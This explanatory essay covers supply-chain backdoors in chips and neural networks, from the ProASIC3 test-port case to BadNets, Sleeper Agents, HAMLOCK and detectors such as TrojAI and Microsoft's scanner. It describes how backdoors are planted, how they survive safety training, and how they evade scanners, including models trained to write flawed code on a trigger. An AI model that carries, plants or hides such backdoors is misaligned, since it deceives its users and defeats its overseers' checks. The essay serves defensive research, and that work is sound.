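The ProASIC3 is a programmable chip that the US company Actel, later part of Microsemi, designed and sold for military and industrial use. Actel assured customers that nobody could read back the private designs they loaded into it, because the chip had no circuitry for doing so.

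Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, showed that it did. They searched for hidden functions through JTAG, a standard port for testing and programming chips:

1. They generated programming files with the maker's own software and worked out which commands the chip used for ordinary operations.
2. They tried the remaining commands to see which ones accepted data, and found many that the manuals did not mention.
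3. They recorded the chip's power draw as it carried out each unknown command. One of the commands required a 128-bit key.
4. They extracted the key from tiny changes in power draw when they guessed parts of it correctly.

The key let them read the customer's design and reprogram secure areas of memory. They also recovered a design they had erased from a chip, because faint traces remained in the memory cells and the hidden functions let them adjust the voltage at which the chip read those cells.

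Ordinary power measurements would not have revealed the key. Skorobogatov and Woods calculated that a standard oscilloscope could register a difference only once 32 bits of a guess were right, and that each guess would take about 15 seconds, so trying all 2³² combinations would take about 2,000 years. Their own equipment needed about a day. It measured a band of frequencies 10,000 times narrower. Electronic noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth, so this alone reduced the noise by a factor of about 100.

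*Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reprints the argument that followed. Microsemi replied that the feature was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. The company said it disabled the facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter it on a customer's chip without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer also set a special fuse, which the company did not tell customers about. They said they could also extract the passcode, and that the hidden key was the same in every ProASIC3 and in three related families of chips, so anyone who extracted it once could use it on all of them.

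Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and, according to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, confirmed that they had found the factory test interface. Both sides therefore agree that the feature exists and that the designer put it there. Skorobogatov and Woods found references to it in Actel's design software and offered them as proof of a "deliberately inserted" backdoor. The references are good evidence that Actel built the feature on purpose, but not that it meant to spy on anyone. The researchers define a backdoor as an undocumented way into a system, and a secret test port fits that definition whatever its purpose.

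The researchers had a patent on their measuring technique and were asking governments for funding, which gave them a reason to make the discovery sound alarming and makes Microsemi's confirmation more important. Microsemi's customers still had a serious problem, because nobody can patch a circuit in silicon and the maker's assurance about reading designs back had been wrong.

The claim that China was responsible came from a misreading. An early draft leaked in May 2012, along with a letter describing an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Many readers took the manufacturer to be a Chinese factory, but Skorobogatov meant Actel, as ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* soon reported. A commenter on Schneier's post also pointed out that the chips seemed to come from a Taiwanese foundry.

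In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), the security researcher Robert Graham also rejected the accusation against China. He thought a foundry would find it prohibitively difficult to add such a complex function, but could more easily change a single bit to reactivate one that the designer had included and then switched off. Nobody has produced evidence that a foundry did this either.

An attacker would normally need to connect equipment to the chip, so the feature is better suited to stealing a design from a captured weapon than to disabling a weapon in flight. But some circuit boards are more exposed. Another of Schneier's commenters, a hardware designer, said he always connected the JTAG port to the board's main processor so that customers could install updates. Someone who broke into that processor over a network might then reach the hidden functions.

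### The Syrian radar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syria's air defences failed to stop them. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) describes how bloggers speculated that the commercial processors in the Syrian radar had a backdoor built in during manufacture, and that a coded signal had temporarily disabled the chips.

Adee presents this as speculation and names no chip, factory or witness. She also reports an anonymous US defence contractor's claim that a European company had built remote kill switches into processors for French military equipment, so that France could disable the equipment if an enemy captured it. Her magazine could not confirm this claim.

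Fulghum, Wall and Butler (2007), reporters who specialised in military aviation, gave another explanation in *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess*. US analysts told them that the Israelis first attacked a single radar site near the Turkish border with electronic weapons and precision bombs. The whole Syrian radar system went off the air almost immediately. The analysts described a mixture of jamming and intrusion into Syria's military networks, which were vulnerable because they were centralised and relied on radio links.

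ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) likewise pointed to a technology resembling Suter, a US system that sends data into enemy antennas. Its operators can see what enemy sensors detect and insert false targets. This account also depends mostly on unnamed officials, and Israel has not published its methods. But it explains the blackout without a trojan, and at least some of the sources had access to US surveillance of the raid.

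The rumour could be useful to Israel even if it is false, because an enemy that distrusts its own radar may replace working equipment or hesitate to rely on it. DefenceTalk quotes the argument that Israel would have good reason to use a kill switch if it had one, and to spread the rumour if it didn't.

### Supermicro and the intercepted routers

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that a unit of China's army had arranged for tiny malicious chips to be added to server circuit boards made by Supermicro, an American company. The chips supposedly gave access to the networks of large US companies. Apple and Amazon, two of the alleged victims, directly denied the report. The National Academies noted in 2019 that nobody had corroborated it.

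Graham (2018), in *Notes on the Bloomberg Supermicro supply chain hack story*, doubted the story, which relied on anonymous sources who did not seem to have enough technical expertise. But he thought some intelligence agency had probably done something similar somewhere, because manufacturing controls were so lax.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021) quotes its claim that 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials knew of federal scrutiny of Supermicro's products. Bloomberg also reported that the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and obtained warrants to monitor a small group of the company's workers. Schneier accepted the new account and wrote that the US government had kept the attack secret for years.

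The second report makes the story harder to dismiss, but an investigation doesn't establish that any hardware was altered. A single altered board would be much better evidence. The German study of a laptop's circuit board showed that an extra chip can be hard to spot, but once someone finds one, other laboratories can photograph, remove and test it. Bloomberg described a campaign that reached many companies, but nobody has publicly produced a board from it.

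The evidence of tampering during delivery is firmer. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, recalls that the NSA subverted Cisco routers on their way to Syria's telephone company. Leaked NSA documents describe staff intercepting packages, altering the equipment and sending it on. Neither Cisco nor a foundry had to cooperate, and the agency knew which customer would receive the altered machines.

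### Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress for tracking exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It did not publish a technical finding.

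Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He also opposed any law requiring such features, because hackers could exploit them. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause work on it. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help data centre operators check where their chips were.

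Both sides had commercial and political reasons for what they said, since China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling there. The software does not confirm the regulator's suspicion, because an optional program is different from a hidden circuit. But the dispute shows how much the word "backdoor" depends on who controls a feature. US officials could see a compulsory location check as a way to enforce export rules, while a Chinese buyer could reasonably see it as giving a foreign government access to its data centre.

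### Feature, mistake or backdoor

An undocumented command that unlocks a chip's protected memory can have several origins, and the circuit can be identical in each case. An engineer may have built it for factory tests and expected it to remain secret. The designer may have bought a test block from another company without knowing everything it could do, which Graham considered possible in Actel's case. Or an intelligence agency may have asked for it.

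Graham estimates that about 20% of home routers and half of industrial control computers contain a backdoor, usually a debugging tool that programmers forgot to disable. If accidents are that common, finding a backdoor is only weak evidence of malice. But a careful attacker would imitate a common accident, so looking accidental is only weak evidence of innocence. If one in 100 such backdoors is malicious and looks exactly like the other 99, an analyst who finds one of the 100 can't tell its purpose from the circuit and should still put the chance of malice at 1%.

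Even when people know what a feature does, the same ambiguity affects how they describe it. According to TechSpot's *China not responsible for US "military chip" backdoor*, Graham told reporters that the ProASIC3's locked test port could be a security measure against outsiders or a secret backdoor for the maker, and called the choice "open to interpretation". Investigators need design records, correspondence, payment records or a witness to learn the purpose, and the maker controls most of these.

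Whether a weakness was deliberate affects how the buyer should respond. The buyer can ask the maker to correct an honest mistake, but if the maker sabotaged the product, its corrected version may only hide the weakness better. Crypto AG's customers took this risk when they waited for the next machine.

### What an empty record can mean

No one has confirmed a trojan from a foundry. This could be because such attacks are rare, tests usually miss them, or people who find them don't disclose them.

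Chip tampering is plausibly rare because attackers have easier options. The CIA and the BND bought a company, the NSA opened packages, and Israel appears to have broken into a network. Coleman's panel also judged tampering less likely at the foundry than during design, packaging or testing. A foundry caught sabotaging chips could lose most of its business, although a government might accept that loss in a war.

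Poor detection is just as plausible an explanation. Cohen (2007), in *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*, told Congress that buyers usually discover counterfeit chips because they malfunction. In one case, a distributor was accused of selling the US military more than 400 chips and connectors for use on fighters and bombers. Random tests found that about 20% of the purchased parts were counterfeit or failed to meet requirements. A malicious chip that worked normally could have entered the same way unnoticed. Experts interviewed for Cursor's *Kill switches* were reluctant even to estimate how many kill switches exist, because no test can reliably find subtle hidden behaviour.

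How common trojans could be without any being announced depends heavily on how often inspections find them and how often laboratories publish what they find. Suppose laboratories have thoroughly inspected 300 types of chip and nobody has announced a trojan. If inspection always worked and laboratories published every discovery, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of chip types were infected. If inspection found only one trojan in ten and laboratories published half of their discoveries, that limit would rise to almost 20%. The real numbers are unknown, including the number of inspections.

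Governments withhold some of what they know. Cohen said that studies by his institute had identified "plausible instances" in which threats to the integrity of chips were real, but that he could not describe them in public. He did not report an actual attack. Crypto AG is better evidence of how long secrecy can last, because the Swiss intelligence service had reliable information more than 26 years before the proof was published. Victims may stay silent to avoid embarrassment, and an intelligence service that discovers another's backdoor may keep it secret in order to use it.

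Yet Crypto AG's secret was never perfectly kept. Employees and customers found weaknesses in the 1970s, and newspapers were writing about the company in the 1990s. A foundry that sabotaged chips for many customers over decades would probably also leave evidence, such as flaws that engineers couldn't explain, but a single employee who altered one batch for one weapon might not.

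## Planting and finding backdoors in neural networks

Some of the researchers who studied untrusted foundries later studied the same problem in machine learning. Siddharth Garg co-wrote the 2013 paper that proposed k-security for split manufacturing, and then *Verifiable ASICs*. In 2017 he, Tianyu Gu and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt published *BadNets*, about companies that train neural networks for customers who lack the computers to do it themselves. The customer describes a task, gets back a file of weights and can test the network's performance, but does not see how the company trained it. *BadNets* treats the training company like an untrusted foundry.

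### A stop sign with a sticker

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) credit *BadNets* with the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. In its main experiment, Gu and colleagues acted as a dishonest trainer of a network that reads US traffic signs. They added a small sticker, such as a yellow square, to signs in some of the training photographs and mislabeled those photographs. The finished network read ordinary signs about as well as one trained without the altered photographs, so it would have passed a customer's tests. But it classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

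The backdoor also survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network to read Swedish signs, and the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. The networks were small by today's standards, but mixing mislabelled examples into the training data remains the most common method in published attacks.

An attacker who already has a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing them directly, without training. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that needs only 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each. On language models with up to 6 billion weights, its triggers often worked nearly every time.

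An attacker can also change the network's structure by adding a branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) compares this branch to a trojan gate in a chip. In one experiment it reviews, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data. The added branch still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for a *BadNets*-style backdoor.

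Most open models use a published structure, so buyers can often rule out an added branch by loading the weights into their own copy of the standard code. That copy serves as a golden reference for everything except the weights. Reading the supplied code is less reliable. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

### Inspecting weights instead of silicon

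Downloaded models are easier to inspect than chips in several ways. All copies of a model file are identical, which anyone can confirm by comparing cryptographic hashes. The results of examining one copy therefore apply to every copy, whereas a chip buyer has to judge a batch from a sample that is destroyed during inspection.

Inspection also leaves the model intact, so any number of laboratories can examine the same one and check each other's findings. They can read every weight exactly and record every intermediate value while the model runs. Models have no equivalent of the process variation between chips. The laboratories can also change one weight, repeat the same input and see what difference it makes.

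The main difficulty is knowing what to look for, since there is no equivalent of a chip's layout to compare the weights with. Easy inspection also helps adaptive attackers, who can test their backdoors against public scanners before releasing a model.

### TrojAI's test rounds

IARPA, the agency behind the split-manufacturing test chips, announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program in 2019 to develop ways to detect backdoors in finished models. NIST and its partners built 19,264 networks for the program, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, research teams received labelled examples and wrote a detector. NIST then used machines cut off from the internet to test the detectors on networks the teams had never seen.

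The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, malware detection, simulated agents and language models with up to 9 billion weights. The program's main score became the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis computes statistics, such as how widely the weights in each layer vary, and trains a program to use them to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. It is fast and needs no test inputs. Trigger inversion works backwards from the effect of a trigger. For an image classifier, a program searches for a small patch that makes the network mistake one category for another, and the network is suspect if the program finds one.

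Reese and colleagues report these scores, among others:

| Task | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, first four rounds | Trigger inversion | 0.90–0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | Trigger inversion | 0.93 |
| Finding objects in images | Weight analysis | 0.75 |
| Answering questions about a text | Weight analysis | 0.95 |
| Controlling simulated agents, two rounds | Weight analysis | 0.99 and 0.95 |
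| Detecting malware, three rounds | Weight analysis | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Large language models, 2024 | Inversion of the attacker's reply | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did worse on larger networks, which have more spare capacity for hiding a backdoor. Trigger inversion was less affected by network size but took far more computation.

BAIT, a scanner from Purdue University's team, got the perfect score. It looks for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and follows the most likely continuations. A clean model's continuation depends heavily on the prompt, but a backdoored model that has learned one fixed reply tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of that reply, whatever the prompt.

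That round's test set had only 12 models. If half had backdoors, ranking all six correctly would be unlikely by luck but still consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 61%. BAIT also scored 0.98 on a set of 125 models, though its developers had made most of them.

The triggers in the official test models also worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on the official test on models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers barely affected detection. An attacker may accept an unreliable trigger if many people use the model, since the trigger needs to work only occasionally.

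A high-scoring detector's flags would also be less reliable outside the competition, where backdoors are presumably much rarer. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector correctly classifies 94% of clean models and 94% of backdoored ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 5,994, so about one flagged model in 65 would have a backdoor.

### Unfamiliar models and natural flaws

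The evaluators swapped detectors among three of the image rounds to see whether they worked on networks unlike those they were written for. One team's detector did well on the third round, the round it was written for, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's fourth-round detector also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third. This was a mild test because all three rounds involved image classifiers. Teams had to do substantial work to adapt a detector from images to language.

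Changing a model's architecture generally degraded detection less than changing its training settings, such as how much each training step adjusts the weights. This is inconvenient for a buyer, who can see the architecture but often has to rely on the maker's account of the settings.

Many false alarms came from flaws that nobody had planted. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it like a backdoor. In object detection, patches found by trigger inversion could fool even clean networks on more than half of the images. Reconstructed triggers for real backdoors often worked only 50 to 70% of the time, so planted backdoors were hard to distinguish from natural flaws. As with chips, finding an exploitable flaw is weak evidence that the maker planted it.

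Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but that language models remain an unsolved "security crisis", despite a perfect score. The competition's language models mostly had simple triggers, whereas newer attacks respond to a topic or to the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible inputs to search.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

Even a much better test of inputs and outputs would have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how a maker can plant a backdoor that nobody else can trigger. It uses a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign their files:

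1. The maker creates a secret signing key and a matching public key.
2. The maker adds a check to the network that uses the public key to look for a valid signature hidden in the input.
3. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the maker wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.
4. To use the backdoor, the maker slightly changes an ordinary input, for example in the last digits of its numbers, so that it contains a valid signature.

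Nobody can produce a valid signature in a practical amount of time without the secret key, so no efficient test that only tries inputs and observes outputs will find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the clean one. Near misses don't help, because an almost correct signature is still invalid. The proof depends on the signature method being secure, as does much of internet security.

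Someone who reads the weights may still be able to spot this backdoor, since the network must contain the machinery for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a buyer who has all the weights and the training data. This holds only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The maker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution than usual, and telling the two apart is as hard as problems that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

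Today's language models are not built this way, so the stronger proof doesn't cover them. Childress and colleagues omit this restriction, which makes the result sound more general than it is. But nobody has proved that a buyer can always find a backdoor in a language model's weights.

A buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks whose correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern. In the simplest case, the correct answer f satisfies

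f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of asking the model about x, the buyer picks a random r, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts. Both questions look random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction gives the right answer at least 98% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

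The method relies on a pattern in the task, so it works no matter how the maker hid the backdoor. But writing a program and summarising a report have no such pattern, and nobody knows how to disguise these requests and then recover the answer by subtraction.

### Training a backdoor away

The obvious way for a buyer who has the weights to remove a backdoor is to train the network further. Selective Amnesia, a method from TrojAI, first retrains the network on randomly labelled pictures until it can no longer do its original task and any backdoor stops working. It then retrains the network on the original task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The buyer doesn't need to know what the trigger is or whether one exists.

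TrojAI scored such repairs on both how much they weakened the attack and how much ability the network kept:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that halves the attack's success rate and preserves 90% of the network's accuracy scores 0.45.

One team scored 0.97 on image classifiers by correcting each network's internal values as it ran. Triggers then worked only 7% of the time, and the networks kept nearly all their accuracy. However, the team had trained its correction program on 288 earlier networks with examples of triggered pictures, and a real attacker would not supply such examples.

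Language models were much harder to repair. In late 2024 the best entry scored only 0.52, and its repaired models still responded to the trigger about 66% of the time. Part of that score came from clean models, where there was no attack to remove. Another entry reduced the attack's success to about 40%, but its models scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

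Similarly, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Neither further training on good examples nor reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, reliably removed the backdoor. It was most persistent in the largest models.

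Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. Sometimes this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the researchers' test prompts but still responded to the real trigger, which would give a developer false confidence.

Backdoors planted earlier in training can also last. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pretraining text. Three of the four types of attack were still measurable after the usual later training. The exception was an attack meant to make the model ignore its safety rules.

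Further training can remove some backdoors, despite the failures in these experiments. Some methods work well on image classifiers, and a buyer who retrained a language model for long enough would probably overwrite much of what it had learned. But the buyer could not tell when the backdoor was gone, and extensive retraining would use up much of the money saved by downloading a finished model.

### Microsoft's scanner

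In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the payload and relies on three signals:

- **Leaked training data.** Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. When the researchers prompted backdoored models with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat, the models often reproduced pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
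- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the part of a language model's calculation that determines how much each piece of the input influences the next word. In a backdoored model, the trigger draws attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable, because one reply crowds out all the others.
- **Loose triggers.** Incomplete or misspelled versions of a trigger often work as well. In some models, a single fragment is enough.

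The scanner collects leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It only has to run the model, which takes much less computing than training it.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors that its researchers had planted. Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false-alarm rate low. But its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a buyer can't tell from it how much to trust a clean result.

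The company says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It has more trouble when the payload varies, as with insecure code tailored to each request. Early results there are promising, but the gap is serious for a buyer worried about a coding assistant. The scanner also can't examine a model offered only through an online service, and the company has not tested it on models that process images or sound.

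Other researchers also look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal values whether a backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues report that in tests on language models, probes detected backdoors well, often best in the early and middle layers. But the probes' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the backdoor, and fitting a probe usually requires examples of the trigger at work. Researchers who tried to break a model's internal values into separate, understandable features had difficulty isolating the backdoor without similar examples.

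### Planted backdoors and real makers

Nearly all this evidence comes from researchers who added a backdoor to a clean language model. TrojAI did this in every language-model round because training such models from scratch would have taken too much computing. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this method can make detection much easier, since an analyst can compare the altered weights with the originals. The test is realistic for attacks in which a stranger alters a popular model and uploads it under a similar name.

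A maker who plans a backdoor from the start never has to release a clean version of the model. The maker can also spread the poisoned examples through the whole training run, which might leave fewer memorised pieces for Microsoft's scanner to find. TrojAI trained many of its image classifiers from scratch, which comes closer to this situation, but those networks were far smaller than a modern language model.

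The scanner relies partly on the backdoor responding to inputs that only resemble the trigger, and the maker can train the model to ignore those inputs. Mada reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that the security company AISLE used such near misses in training to plant the same backdoor in five open-weight coding models, and that it activated in every fix to the Linux kernel and in none of the other test tasks.

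Nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoor that a real maker planted during the main training run, so no published detection rate covers this case. TrojAI's researchers scanned models in public collections and found no coordinated attack. The security company Protect AI has flagged suspicious structures in some public models, including SoccerTwos, but Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that these structures can be triggered. The lack of confirmed cases is as ambiguous here as it is for foundry trojans.

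### A backdoor split between weights and chip

All these inspections depend on the hardware running the weights faithfully. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put an entire backdoor into an accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural networks. When the chip receives a particular traffic-sign network, its trojan replaces 30 of the weights, or 0.069%. The network then classifies a stop sign with the trigger on it as a right-of-way sign. The model file outside the chip never changes, so inspecting it or checking its signature can't reveal the backdoor.

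The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. Because a chipmaker rarely knows which model a customer will run, the attacker can obtain the model later and then load replacement weights into the trojan, for example while a car is in a workshop. The attack is demanding because it requires access to both the chip's production and the finished car.

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, divide the backdoor between the model and the chip. One of the researchers, Swarup Bhunia, had earlier worked on MERO and the public collection of practice trojans for chips. The attack works as follows:

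1. The attacker alters the weights of one to three neurons, the network's basic units, so that they produce unusually large values when a small square appears in a picture. The network still classifies the picture correctly.
2. A trojan in the chip watches those neurons. It needs to check only a few bits of each value to see whether the value is positive or unusually large.
3. When all the watched neurons respond, another circuit increases the score of the category that the attacker wants.

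On ordinary hardware, at most 0.6% of pictures with the square ended up in the attacker's category. With the trojan, 93 to 100% did, across four standard image datasets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

Two scanners for backdoored models flagged none of the networks altered for HAMLOCK, but this is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because the scanners also missed a conventional backdoor used for comparison. Two methods that look for triggered pictures provide better evidence. They caught 81 to 100% of the triggered pictures for the conventional backdoor but did no better than chance against HAMLOCK, because the altered network on its own never makes the mistake they look for.

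The claim that the chip's half of the attack is practically undetectable is weaker, because Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware tests. Their trojan added up to 0.1% to the chip's area and, in one design, 3.4% to its power draw. In 2007 simulations by Agrawal and colleagues, power fingerprinting detected trojans of about that relative size, though a buyer would need clean chips for comparison. The attack is also limited to image classifiers on custom accelerators for small devices. Amgain and colleagues excluded the general-purpose processors that run most large language models.

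Proofs of inference should detect both attacks, because when either trojan activates, the chip's output no longer matches what the model file would produce. But producing the proofs would be a heavy burden for the small, low-power devices that use these accelerators.

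## Vouching for how a model was made

A buyer who can't reliably find a backdoor in a finished model can ask for evidence of how the maker produced it. Chip buyers have done this by accrediting foundries and searching their process data, but model buyers have less evidence available. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 publications on the history of language models' training data and describe that history as still opaque.

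To rule out a planted backdoor, the evidence would have to show that the weights came from the stated data and that nobody had poisoned that data. Most of the technical work addresses only the first requirement.

### Signed records of data and code

A signed log is the easiest evidence to produce. At each step, such as filtering the text, training and later fine-tuning, the maker's software computes a fingerprint of every file that goes in or comes out, and the maker signs the list of fingerprints. This takes very little computing compared with training, so it is practical for a model of any size.

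A valid signature on a training log, like one on a model file, doesn't guarantee that the contents are what the maker claims. A maker could list 1,000 files and train on 1,001, just as a foundry could edit its own production records. The log is more useful when an honest maker has a dishonest data supplier. If someone later finds poisoned text in a public dataset, the logs show which models were trained on it.

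Even an honest maker may struggle to complete the log. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data". It cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found ambiguous or missing licence and authorship information in widely used text collections. A language model could fill in the missing entries, but the paper warns that the model might invent them.

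### Looking for traces of the stated data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's methods relies on a model predicting a passage unusually well just after training on it. This advantage fades as training continues. If the trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals, a verifier can check whether the passages listed for each interval show this improvement.

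The maker also has to commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. Otherwise a dishonest maker could try many seeds and keep a convenient one. These checks work with most current ways of training large models, and they detected every known attack from earlier research on proving that training took place.

Secretly added training data is harder to catch, because every listed passage can leave its trace even if the maker also trained on unlisted data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested the method on a model with 100 million weights and found that it could not reliably detect added data. This is a serious weakness for buyers worried about backdoors, because attackers usually plant them by adding a few poisoned examples.

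### Repeating a sample of the updates

Liu and Sharma's own method records every update, which is the small adjustment a training program makes to the weights after each batch of data:

1. The program commits to a fingerprint of the batch.
2. It multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and records a fingerprint of the result, before and after the update.
3. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or alter a record without breaking the chain.
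4. It picks about 1% of updates at random and repeats them, to check that the stated data and procedure give the recorded result.

The multiplication in the second step makes it hard to swap in different weights between updates, because a change that leaves the result the same has to alter many weights at once. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model to misbehave without changing its fingerprint, and the check detected every attempt they reported.

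The largest model they tested had 2.02 billion weights. Recording and checking made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. They report a near-certain chance of detecting undeclared data in amounts that earlier studies found were enough to poison a model.

The result depends on how the attacker spreads the data. Liu and Sharma distributed it evenly over the run, so it affected many updates. If the program repeats 1% of updates, an attack that affects k of them has a probability of about 0.99ᵏ of going undetected, which is 5% for 300 updates but 90% for ten. An attacker could therefore pack the undeclared text into ten updates near the end of training. A backdoor planted so quickly might be weak, but nobody has shown that it would fail. Repeating half of all updates would catch this attack 99.9% of the time, but would increase the computing needed for training by roughly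 half.

The method also assumes that the maker can't tamper with the program that signs the records, even though the program runs on the maker's own machines. Liu and Sharma hide the program's keys by scrambling its code, and describe its resistance to forgery as an engineering assumption. That assumption is reasonable for their main purpose, stopping researchers from exaggerating their results, but much less reasonable for a maker with a government's help and months to take the program apart. They also describe a slower version that replaces the scrambled code with cryptographic proofs.

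### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to trust the maker's software. It shows that a stated procedure, applied to a particular dataset, produced a particular set of weights, and can do so without revealing the data. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such a proof does reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The paper notes that most early work dealt with simple models such as decision trees.

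Proofs of inference cover one run of a finished network, but training runs the network many times and updates its weights after each run. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update would take up to 200 seconds for a model with 2 billion weights and up to 11 hours for one with 400 billion. Training a model can take hundreds of thousands of updates.

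Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a language model is prohibitively expensive. Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang dispute this in their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Liang and colleagues tackle the easier problem of proving how well a finished model predicts test passages. The maker commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the passages, then proves the result without showing the auditor the weights. The time this takes doesn't depend on how long training took. It was 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, although that figure covers only some of the model's operations. Despite its name, the method gives no evidence about the training data. A backdoored model would score normally unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test passages.

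A full proof would be most valuable after someone reports a suspicious trigger. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the maker first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that dataset. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data. For example, they could ask how many documents contain the suspected trigger, and the maker would have to prove the answer without publishing the documents.

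### Attested hardware

Some processors hold a secret key from the factory and use it to sign a statement of which program they are running. This is called attestation. In training, the signed statement could link the fingerprints of the data, the program and the resulting weights. Attestation mostly adds hashing and encryption, so it could in principle cover much larger models than a mathematical proof can.

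The buyer then has to trust the processor's designer and foundry instead of the model's maker. Anyone who copied the processor's signing key during manufacture could sign false statements, and a trojan could make the processor run one program while attesting to another. The model's maker also keeps the machines in its own building, where it has time to attack them physically. Attestation is better evidence when the chip's supplier and the model's maker have no reason to cooperate, such as when a buyer trusts an American chip company but not the foreign laboratory that uses its chips.

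### Retraining an open model

A "fully open" model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. OpenEuroLLM, a European project, released its first such model, Prelude 9B, in December 2026. A buyer who doubts the maker's account of such a model can train a new copy instead of using the published weights.

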